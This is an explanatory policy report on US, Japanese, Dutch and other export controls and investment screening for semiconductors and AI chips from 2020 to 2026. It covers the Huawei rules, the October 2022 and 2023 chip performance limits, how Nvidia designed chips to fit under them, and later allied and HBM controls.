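BIS turned to the second category in August 2020 with *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). It was considering items already on the market that needed no licence for most buyers, even in countries under an arms embargo. Its examples were chipmaking equipment and related software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, which it said could be tied to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela. BIS also asked for examples of controls based on the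 end use or end user, which was sensible for chipmaking equipment because the same machine can make chips for home appliances or missiles.

Counts of the technologies that BIS added vary by source. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) listed eight in a November 2021 presentation, *経済安全保障を巡る国内外の動向と我が国の対応について* (2021). Seven followed multilateral agreements, including software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips. The United States acted alone on the eighth, AI software for analysing geographic images. By April 2022 the official count was 38, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Having Trouble Identifying Specific Emerging Tech, Official Says* (2022). The higher figure may overstate what the new law achieved. The law firm Linklaters says in *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update*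 that BIS might have been able to introduce some of these controls under existing multilateral agreements, though section 1758 sometimes let it fill gaps or move faster.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Must Speed Up Foundational Tech Controls or Lose ECRA Authority* (2022) reported that BIS had apparently issued no control under the "foundational" label by then. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, told an advisory committee that she was "not quite at the stage of begging" industry for suggestions, but expected to be soon.

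The delay also affected investment screening. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a paper for a congressional commission on China, criticised the slow progress and unclear method. According to METI's summary, the missing definitions prevented CFIUS from requiring filings for some risky investments, such as those in AI start-ups, and created uncertainty that discouraged investment more broadly than necessary in fields such as robotics.

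In May 2022 BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". It announced the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* calls the proposal "otherwise routine". The toxins seemed foundational because they occur in nature, but new ways of isolating and purifying them seemed emerging. BIS added that one company can have a technology in production while others are still developing it. It would now use the single label "Section 1758 technologies". The change did not affect investment filings, because both categories already counted as critical.

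BIS admitted that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" had sometimes delayed controls, and the law had never required it. The two words describe how mature a technology is, which has little to do with how dangerous it would be in a rival's hands. BIS continued to add controls, and in August 2022 it applied its new label, "Section 1758 technologies", to software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor, among other items.

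### Huawei

BIS moved much faster against a single firm, Huawei. It had a precedent in ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, which the Obama administration put on the Entity List in 2016 for re-exporting items to Iran in breach of US sanctions. ZTE settled and came off the list a year later. In May 2019 BIS listed Huawei, purportedly for similar reasons, as Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points*.

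After the listing, suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei anything subject to US export rules, though a temporary licence allowed some transactions to continue. But many of the chips Huawei needed were not subject to those rules. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors for phones and network equipment, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Their US content was below the 25 percent threshold, and the foreign direct product rule of the time did not cover them, so TSMC kept supplying Huawei. Some American chipmakers also resumed shipments of products they made abroad.

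In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates had designed, if a foreign factory made them with specified US equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and had until mid-September to deliver chips already in production. Huawei could still buy standard chips from another designer, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if they came from the same factory, because the rule depended on who had designed the chip.

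BIS closed this gap in August. The revised rule applied to foreign items made with specified US technology or equipment whenever Huawei was a party to the sale or the item was going into a Huawei product. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list. Steinfeld writes that essentially anything relevant to developing 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, now faced a presumption of denial.

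The rules cut off Huawei's supply of its best chips almost immediately. The head of its consumer business said in August 2020 that production of its most advanced phone processors would end in mid-September, which left the company dependent on its stockpile. In November it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Revenue fell nearly 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor. Huawei survived, helped by its other businesses and by US licences for less advanced products, including Qualcomm's 4G phone chips. It later became China's main designer of AI chips.

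### Drawing the line around a firm

The Huawei rules targeted a company rather than a level of chip performance, so they covered cheap phone chips as well as fast network processors. BIS did not have to decide how powerful a chip must be to warrant control, or keep revising that threshold as its predecessors had done with MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). A performance threshold would have missed most of the ordinary components that Huawei needed to stay in business.

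This approach was also procedurally simpler, because BIS can add a firm to the Entity List without asking for public comments, as Steinfeld notes, whereas section 1758 requires a comment period. Between May 2019 and August 2020, BIS listed Huawei and twice tightened its access to chips. In the same period, the search for emerging technologies led to only one control that the United States imposed alone, by METI's count.

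The weakness of restricting a single firm is that other firms can keep buying. Other Chinese phone makers could still get the chips that Huawei could not, and Honor could return to American suppliers after Huawei sold it. The rules badly damaged Huawei's business but did much less to limit China's overall access to chips.

In December 2020 BIS combined the two approaches when it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Equipment and materials "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below faced a presumption of denial, while BIS judged other items case by case. Steinfeld calls this the most explicit distinction until then between advanced and older chips. But many machines can be used for several generations of chips. A machine that works at both 14 and 7 nanometres is not uniquely required for either, so the strict rule probably covered little.

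The 10-nanometre line also had little connection to the chips used in weapons at the time. Bradford, Li and Waxman observe in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the latest iPhone might use 3-nanometre chips, while America's newest stealth fighter still relies on systems with 90-nanometre chips. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on future uses, including AI, than as a way to keep China from building today's aircraft.

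### One machine from the Netherlands

A product control can affect a whole industry if the product is scarce enough. In 2018 the Dutch government granted ASML a licence to send an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to a customer in China, reportedly SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had looked into blocking the sale, but the machine had too little US content to meet the 25 percent threshold. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited Washington in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of the sale. The Dutch government let the licence expire, and ASML did not ship the machine.

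The machine was close to the Bucy report's idea of "keystone" equipment, and a Chinese chipmaker had no other supplier. But the United States needed Dutch cooperation to stop the sale, whereas it had used its own rules to cut off Huawei's supply of chips from Taiwan.

### Screening in Japan, the EU and Britain

Other governments widened their reviews of foreign investment at the same time. Each had to decide which companies were sensitive and which investors it could safely ignore.

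| Law | What counts as sensitive | When the main rule applies | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019 revision | Designated sectors, including a stricter "core" group: arms, aircraft, space, nuclear, dual-use goods, cybersecurity, and parts of telecoms, energy, water and rail | Before a foreign investor acquires 1 percent of a listed company, down from 10 percent | Many passive investors, under tighter conditions in core sectors |
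| EU, 2019 regulation | Factors to consider, including dual-use items, semiconductors, AI, robotics, infrastructure, personal data and the media | When a member state reviews a direct investment from outside the EU | Purely financial investments that bring no influence over the company |
| UK, 2021 Act | 17 sectors, including AI, advanced materials, computing hardware, quantum technology and military and dual-use goods | Before a buyer's stake rises above 25, 50 or 75 percent | Smaller stakes and purchases of assets, although ministers may still review them |

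Japan exempts most ordinary shareholders from the advance filing that its 1 percent threshold would otherwise require, provided they take no board seat, don't propose selling off sensitive businesses and don't seek access to secret technology. In core sectors, ordinary investors must also stay below 10 percent and keep out of committees that make important decisions about those businesses. Foreign financial institutions have more freedom, while state-owned investors generally can't use the exemption. The exemption therefore depends mainly on what shareholders do with their shares, whereas the American filing test depends on where an investor comes from and who owns it.

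Japan regulates exports and inward investment under the same law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and its concerns go beyond military technology. In a 2021 presentation, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) listed advanced chips among the industries Japan might lose to state-backed competition, and ordinary chips among the goods for which it might become too dependent on one country. A government can therefore consider an ordinary chip safe to export and still worry about who controls its production.

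The EU regulation left each decision to the country receiving the investment rather than creating a European version of CFIUS. Since October 2020, governments have had to notify one another and the European Commission of the investments they screen, and the Commission may give an opinion. The regulation did not require members to have a screening system, and only about half had one when it was adopted. An investor could therefore face a full review in Germany and none in a neighbouring country, a gap that the EU revisited when it later revised the regulation.

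The British law, which took effect in January 2022, applies to all buyers, including British ones. A deal completed without required approval is legally void. That made precise definitions important, and the government narrowed several of them after consulting industry. It limited the AI sector to companies working on three uses: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. A company that used AI only to recommend films would normally fall outside the sector, however advanced its model was.

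## October 2022 to October 2023: The first numerical limits on AI chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in US export control policy at a summit on emerging technology. He said that export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. For technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (White House, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

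The computer limits of the 1990s were a sliding scale of this kind, because officials kept raising them as ordinary machines improved. If a limit never rises, American chips get better while the best chip a rival can buy stays the same, so the American lead grows without any new decision. Sullivan also cited that year's sanctions against Russia to argue that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as prevent harm.

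On 12 October, five days after BIS issued the first limits on AI chips, Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence" in a second *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that think tanks and universities had used the phrase for years and that the government was now putting it into practice. The yard is the few technologies the government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. Sullivan wanted the yard to include "chokepoints", the points in a supply chain where a rival depends on American or allied technology.

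The two speeches are hard to reconcile because the slogan was about restricting few technologies, while a government that wants the largest possible lead can always find a reason to restrict another. BIS widened its limits on AI chips about a year later.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS did not use section 1758, the procedure for emerging technologies, because it would have had to consult the public first. It cited the urgency of countering China and took comments afterwards. The chip limits took effect on 21 October. They created the control-list entry 3A090, which covered a chip only if it reached both of these values:

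- a score of 4,800 or more, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, counting both directions and all connections together

The score is essentially what BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). According to the rule in the Federal Register, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The transfer rate excluded traffic between the chip and its working memory, so it measured how well chips could work together in a cluster but not how quickly each chip could fetch its own data.

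A chip that met both conditions needed a licence for export to China, with a presumption of denial, and so did any computer containing such a chip. BIS expected about 1,600 more licence applications a year. Chips that missed either condition usually fell into a much less restricted class, which started at 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second. These chips needed a licence for export to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but an ordinary Chinese company could buy them without one.

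The limits also applied to chips made in foreign factories that used specified American technology. A Chinese company that used certain American software to design a chip above the limits needed a US licence to send the design to a factory abroad, such as one of TSMC's in Taiwan. BIS justified this requirement by citing earlier chips that Chinese firms had designed and then diverted to military use. It also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

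### Supercomputers and the work of US persons

BIS added an end-use test for cases the chip limits might miss. Exporters needed a licence for certain other items on the control list if they knew the items would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

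This test measures the total, so in principle it can cover a large cluster of permitted chips. But an operator might stay outside the definition by spreading the same machines over more space. One commenter on the rule also noted that a Chinese buyer could start with a smaller system and quietly expand it later with parts from another supplier. The Stanford researchers had raised the same problem in 1995 about computers with room for extra processor boards.

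A third restriction applied to people. From 12 October, US persons needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced-node chips in China. The term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. Support meant shipping or servicing equipment, or facilitating a shipment, even if US export rules did not cover the equipment itself. For example, an American engineer could need a licence to repair a wholly Japanese machine in a Chinese chip factory.

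BIS based this restriction on its power over work that contributes to weapons of mass destruction. That power had generally applied only when a person knew about the weapons use. BIS argued that such use had become too hard to detect because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS therefore required a licence even when the final use was unknown.

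In 2023 BIS excluded clerical and administrative work, published information, and fundamental research. A commenter warned that some Americans would give up their nationality to keep helping China build advanced chips. BIS replied in the Federal Register that it "highly discourages" this but has no authority over immigration.

### How the A800 and H800 escaped

BIS appears to have used Nvidia's A100, the company's leading data-centre chip of 2020, as the benchmark for its limits. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), and has a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS set one limit about 4 percent below that score and the other exactly at that transfer rate. The A100's successor, the H100, scores about 15,800 and was far above both limits.

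Because the limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to bring only one measure below its threshold. For the Chinese market it made the A800, which kept the A100's score of 4,992 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified H100, and it could be exported freely even though its score was more than three times the processing limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, but these matter much more for scientific simulation than for AI.

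The rationale for the transfer condition was that training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave them idle. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that BIS overrated this obstacle and underrated what a buyer could do with many weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised how the work was divided among them to make up for the slower connections. The lower transfer rate made more work for its engineers but did not keep them from building competitive models.

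CSIS adds that manufacturers could have sold chips with "configurable" speeds and let customers raise them later. This loophole is doubtful, because 3A090 also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate. Nvidia did not need it, since the A800 and H800 complied openly.

### The rewrite of October 2023

BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, several of them about how to calculate a chip's score. The calculation depended on counting "operations", a term the rule left undefined and chipmakers used inconsistently. BIS replaced the score with total processing performance (TPP), which counts multiply-and-add steps, so that two engineers with the same data sheet should get the same answer.

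The larger change was that BIS dropped the transfer test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under control, so the A800 and H800 needed licences for export to China. BIS said in one reply to commenters that the test remained, but the new thresholds did not include it.

BIS also added limits on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 810 square millimetres into three, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimetres. Under a TPP limit alone, all three could be exported freely, although together they could do the same work as the original. Their density is about 5.93, just above BIS's strictest density limit of 5.92.

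A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 has a density of 5.92 if it measures about 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest chip that factories can print. The density limit therefore holds smaller chips to roughly the same standard as a full-sized chip at the TPP limit.

The new entry had two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
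| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice may replace a licence |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | The same |

The TPP threshold of 1,600 applies only to chips that also meet a density threshold, although CSIS describes the change simply as a reduction from 4,800 to 1,600. A chip below 1,600 is outside both tiers however dense it is, so buyers can still use a version of the small-chip method if they are willing to connect even more chips.

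The notice procedure is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter tells BIS about a planned sale, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review it. If they object, the exporter can't use the exception. It is never available for military buyers or uses.

BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries where it feared diversion, 43 by CSIS's count. It applied a presumption of approval to most applications for these countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

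### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule change. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Dividing that by its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.9.

The H20 is far from the upper tier. It comes much closer to the lower one. One route into that tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 misses it by 32 points, or 1.3 percent. The other begins at a density of 3.2, which the H20 misses by about 9 percent. When Nvidia introduced the chip, it therefore needed neither a licence under 3A090 nor advance notice for an ordinary Chinese customer. (Washington later dealt with H20 sales separately, in 2025.)

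The H20's size helps to keep it outside the limits. If Nvidia had fitted the same computing power into 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have fallen into the lower tier. The H20 is about as large as the H100 but has only 15 percent of its TPP. The density measure, which was meant to catch small, efficient chips, therefore gave Nvidia a reason to sell a chip that uses its area inefficiently.

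The end of the transfer test also allowed Nvidia to restore the fast connections it had removed from the A800 and H800. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, 50 percent faster than the A100.

### Gaming cards and other exempt products

A strict density limit could also have covered many graphics cards for video games. BIS exempted chips of any density if their TPP is below 4,800 and their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

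Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card at the time, was too powerful to qualify. It performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Its chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7. The 2022 rule had not covered the card because its connections to other chips were far too slow. The 2023 rule put it in the upper tier with the H100, but as a gaming product it was eligible for the notice procedure, which was closed to upper-tier chips for data centres.

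A card 10 percent slower would have a TPP of about 4,760 and be exempt. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, its density of 7.8 would put it in the upper tier. The rules treat chips in this range according to the use their maker intends and advertises, although a buyer can install gaming cards in a server.

BIS said it wanted to keep the limits from covering more and more chips outside data centres as technology improved. The exemption only delays that spread, because its ceiling is fixed. The best gaming card had already passed 4,800 when BIS wrote the rule, and cheaper cards will follow as each generation gets faster. Ordinary desktop computers overtook the MTOPS limits in the same way.

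Classification can also depend on the product that contains the chip. BIS told commenters that 4A090, its entry for computers with restricted chips, covered general-purpose computers, and that it would not classify a network router or DNA sequencing machine as one.

### What the measures track

TPP mainly measures a chip's value for training. During training, a chip processes many examples together and uses each number it fetches from memory many times, so arithmetic is often the bottleneck. The same is true when a model processes a long prompt. The abandoned transfer test also related to training, because it measured how quickly the chips in a cluster could share results, though very large models also need fast connections to run.

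Inference, the use of a finished model, depends more on memory speed when the model is writing an answer, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When serving a single user, the chip must read the whole model for each fragment of text. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H20 can therefore write at most about 57 fragments per second and the H100 about 48, although the H100 has almost seven times the TPP. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the model.

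Performance density indicates how much computing a designer gets from a given area of silicon, which affects a chip's cost. It does not directly track either training or inference. The rule included it to protect the TPP limit.

BIS openly focused on training, and it wrote the 2023 thresholds after learning that chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models. But the dangers it listed, such as faster military planning and automatic target recognition, come from using trained models. Limits on training chips reduce those dangers if China's armed forces depend on models that Chinese developers must train themselves, but much less if they can run models that others have trained and released. BIS did not restrict separate sales of high-bandwidth memory until 2024.

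### How large a gap the limits create

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the resulting disadvantage using 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They checked each chip against the rules using its peak speed, area and transfer rate. For each year, they compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. In 2025, the B300 had the highest TPP available in the United States.

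The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the later limits. The study dates the later limits to 2025, but its chip thresholds are the ones BIS introduced in October 2023.

The larger figure, the gap in 2025, is the product of two ratios. The H100 already had 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and the B300 had about 3.5 times the TPP of the H100. Because the limits stayed fixed while chips improved, the lead grew, as Sullivan wanted.

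The smaller figure is a poor guide to the 2022 rule. That rule did not limit TPP for chips with transfer rates below 600 gigabytes per second, and the H800 matched the H100's TPP. The gap of 3.54 arises because the study counts only chips that Nvidia made, and Nvidia had no reason to design a version of the B300 around the 2022 rule once BIS had replaced it.

Comparing single chips also exaggerates the disadvantage of a buyer who can order more of them. The study found that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, so a Chinese company limited to H20s would pay about five times as much for the same theoretical computing power, before the cost of the extra electricity and connections. The ratio is approximate because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for such chips and the researchers had to estimate the B300's.

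All these comparisons use theoretical peak speeds, which chips can sustain only briefly, and they leave out memory, where the H20 is strongest. They also assume that nobody smuggles better chips into China and that no firm outside American control makes comparable ones. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800, the calculated gap fell back to 3.54.

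### The argument over fixed limits

BIS told commenters that military-civil fusion had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. A published numerical limit on the product avoids the need to judge buyers. It also lets companies plan and leaves trade below the limit alone. Some commenters still found the 2022 rule so complicated that they thought cautious firms would refuse legitimate business, but a numerical limit was easier to fix than a vague test of intentions would have been.

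The main objection to a numerical limit is that companies design chips to fit within it, as Nvidia did twice in about a year. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A government that acts on this threat removes much of the certainty that a published number is supposed to give, because a company can obey the rule and still have the chip it paid to develop restricted.

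A limit can still work when companies design chips to fall just below it. If officials have chosen the right quantity to limit, a chip just below the line is one they have decided they can tolerate. The 2022 limits failed with the H800 because its design reduced transfer speed, a loss programmers could partly work around, and kept all the computing power that mattered for training. The H20 lacked most of that computing power, so the 2023 limits restricted training much better than those of 2022. However, they did not limit memory, a weakness the H20 exposed.

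The numerical limit also has to be right from the start, because corrections are slow. BIS refused calls for longer notice before its rules took effect, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and chipmaking machines. But the first rule, which contained BIS's mistake about transfer rates, stayed in place for about a year before it was replaced. During that time, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and, once Nvidia had released it, the H800.

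## 2023 to 2024: Chipmaking machines, memory, allies and ordinary chips

The rule of October 2022 limited chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips, because China could otherwise have made at home what it could no longer buy. BIS could not give a factory a TPP score, so it set a separate limit for each of three kinds of chip. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study for CSIS, list them:

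- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the working memory a processor uses while it runs, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND, the storage that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

The NAND limit is a minimum number of layers because manufacturers fit more storage into a chip by stacking cells in layers. For logic chips, the nanometre figure mostly names a manufacturing generation and no longer gives the size of any particular part. BIS revised the definitions in December 2024 and again in January 2025, partly to include a measure of how densely DRAM stores data.

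Exporters needed a licence to send almost any item subject to US rules to a plant in China if they knew the plant made chips beyond one of these limits. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned plants and case-by-case review to plants owned by companies from friendly countries.

### One machine for old and new chips

Chipmakers use many of the same machines for chips on both sides of these limits, most importantly deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. The best DUV machines print circuits with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, through a film of water that sharpens the image. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one pass. But a chipmaker with only DUV machines can print one fine pattern as several coarser ones, each slightly offset from the last. This takes more time and spoils more chips, so it costs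 more.

SMIC reportedly used DUV machines to make the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone released in 2023. Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, thought SMIC could reach 5 nanometres with the same equipment, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. The same type of machine also prints 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances. A government that treats DUV machines as general technology leaves chipmakers a costly way to make advanced chips, but restricting the machines also restricts a large industry that makes ordinary ones.

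Regulators first tried to separate better DUV machines from worse ones by overlay, the error in aligning one printed pattern with another. This error has to be small for a chipmaker to build one pattern out of several. In 2023 the Dutch government required licences for water-immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 the United States also restricted machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced plants in China. The Dutch took over the licensing of those older models in September 2024.

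Restricting machines by plant has a different weakness. Even if the seller describes the plant accurately at the time of sale, the buyer can later move the machine from an older plant to an advanced one, or start making better chips in the same plant.

### The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023

American rules could not keep equipment from China if ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to sell it there. In early 2023 the United States reportedly reached a deal with the Japanese and Dutch governments, which both announced their own controls that March. Japan controlled 23 types of equipment for steps such as cleaning wafers, depositing films, etching and lithography. The Dutch list was shorter and consisted mainly of lithography and deposition machines.

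The table compares the three systems as Allen and Goldston found them in March 2025.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed equipment, plus almost any item for an advanced plant in China | 23 types of equipment from July 2023, with later additions | A short list from September 2023, with later additions |
| Names China | Yes | No | No |
| Controls on named firms | Entity List, including chip and AI companies | A list of organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | None |
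| Controls on citizens' work | Covers support for advanced chip plants in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Reach abroad | Foreign direct product rule | None | None |

Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that under these differing rules a Dutch engineer could still help an advanced Chinese plant when an American could not. Japanese and Dutch firms could also sell unlisted items to Chinese companies that their American competitors had to refuse. Even when listed equipment needed a licence, the United States generally refused applications for China, while Japan reportedly did not start from a presumption of denial.

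If a government's export controls do not apply abroad, a firm can also avoid them by moving production there. In 2019 Japan required licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

Japan and the Netherlands took four to six months to put their announced controls into force, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese firms had an obvious reason to buy early, but the figures don't distinguish stockpiling from ordinary growth in demand.

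The narrower lists could still affect ordinary chipmaking. CSIS expected the Japanese controls to make it harder for Chinese plants to expand production at 14 and even 28 nanometres, because Japanese firms had little or no competition for some of the machines.

### What allied law allows

Most allied export laws date from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their control lists come from groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member must agree to an addition and the process can take up to three years. An ally that wants to move faster has to use its national powers, and what these permit varies by country.

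The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023, and Germany added some chipmaking equipment to its national list in July 2024. But German officials told Allen and Goldston that their export controls apply in principle to all countries, and that restrictions on a single country must be sanctions. EU sanctions need every member state's agreement. The EU can oblige its members to require licences for items on the common list, but each government may still approve every application.

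South Korean law gave the government less freedom to impose controls. Until August 2024, the government could follow only control lists agreed by all members of the established international groups. An amendment then allowed it to follow lists agreed by a smaller set of countries, but by March 2025 it had not used this power for advanced chip technology. A separate law against leaks of industrial secrets requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 "national core" technologies.

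Unlike the other allies, Taiwan names China in its export controls, and exporters need a licence to send 12 categories of wafer-making equipment there. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations. No ally had publicly restricted Chinese chip firms in this way when Allen and Goldston wrote three months earlier.

Like the United States, most of its allies can stop their citizens from helping with weapons of mass destruction, but none in the study used that power, as BIS did, to restrict work on advanced chips in China.

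Allen and Goldston conclude that weak legal powers explain only part of the gap, and Japan's record supports this. Its 2023 controls rested on a law first passed in 1949, so it could have acted sooner. Governments also had commercial reasons to hesitate. About 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022 went to customers in China, including foreign firms such as Apple that assemble products there. Around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 were to China.

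### The package of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before President Biden left office, BIS issued two rules that added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers such as Naura. The rules also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and, for the first time, memory sold separately from AI chips.

For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), BIS used a measure that resembles performance density:

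memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the memory stack

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. A stack of 110 square millimetres therefore needs a licence if it is faster than 220 gigabytes per second. One stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second, which gives a result of 7.4 for the same area. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit. A licence exception covers some stacks below 3.3, under conditions that limit who may buy them.

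The new rule covered only HBM sold on its own. If a manufacturer has joined the memory to a processor, BIS classifies the whole product by its processor. Chinese designers such as Huawei therefore lost legal access to new HBM, which made their own AI chips harder to build. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20, the best American AI chip then permitted, with its HBM attached.

BIS applied its existing foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to the HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. For equipment, it wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One covers specified foreign-made machines going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of machines if certain firms on the Entity List are involved in the sale.

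Both can apply to a machine that contains even one chip made with American technology. Allen and Goldston point out that practically all chips fit that description, so almost any modern machine could be covered. The old 25 percent threshold, which had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine outside US rules in 2019, no longer exempts the covered equipment.

BIS then exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A toolmaker in South Korea was subject to US licensing rules, while its competitor in Japan was subject to Japan's. South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

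The exemption gave allies a reason to write their own rules, and it spared Washington a direct dispute with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments it needed most. It also preserved the differences Wolf had described, since Japanese and Dutch firms remained under the lighter system. But both governments extended their lists soon afterwards. In January 2025, Japan announced 21 additions, and the Netherlands announced licence requirements for more measuring and testing equipment, starting that April.

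### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

Some of the most advanced chip plants in China belong to companies from US allies. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes 16-nanometre logic chips, exactly at the American limit. The 2022 rule, if applied strictly, could have cut these plants off from the machines and spare parts they needed to keep running.

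BIS first gave the companies temporary permission, then in October 2023 made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", a status that lets an approved plant receive specified American items without a separate licence for each shipment. TSMC's Nanjing plant later received the same status. The status had no expiry date, which matters for factories that cost billions of dollars and run for decades.

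In August 2025 the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the status from the Korean plants, and it told TSMC that its Nanjing plant would lose it too. The withdrawals took effect on 31 December. BIS described the permissions as a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage, and expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year. It said it intended to let the plants continue their existing work, but not expand or upgrade.

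Around the turn of the year, the United States approved annual licences that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC bring equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026 without applying for each shipment. The plants kept running, but US officials can now reconsider the licences every year, which gives them a say over any upgrade and makes long-term investment in the plants much riskier.

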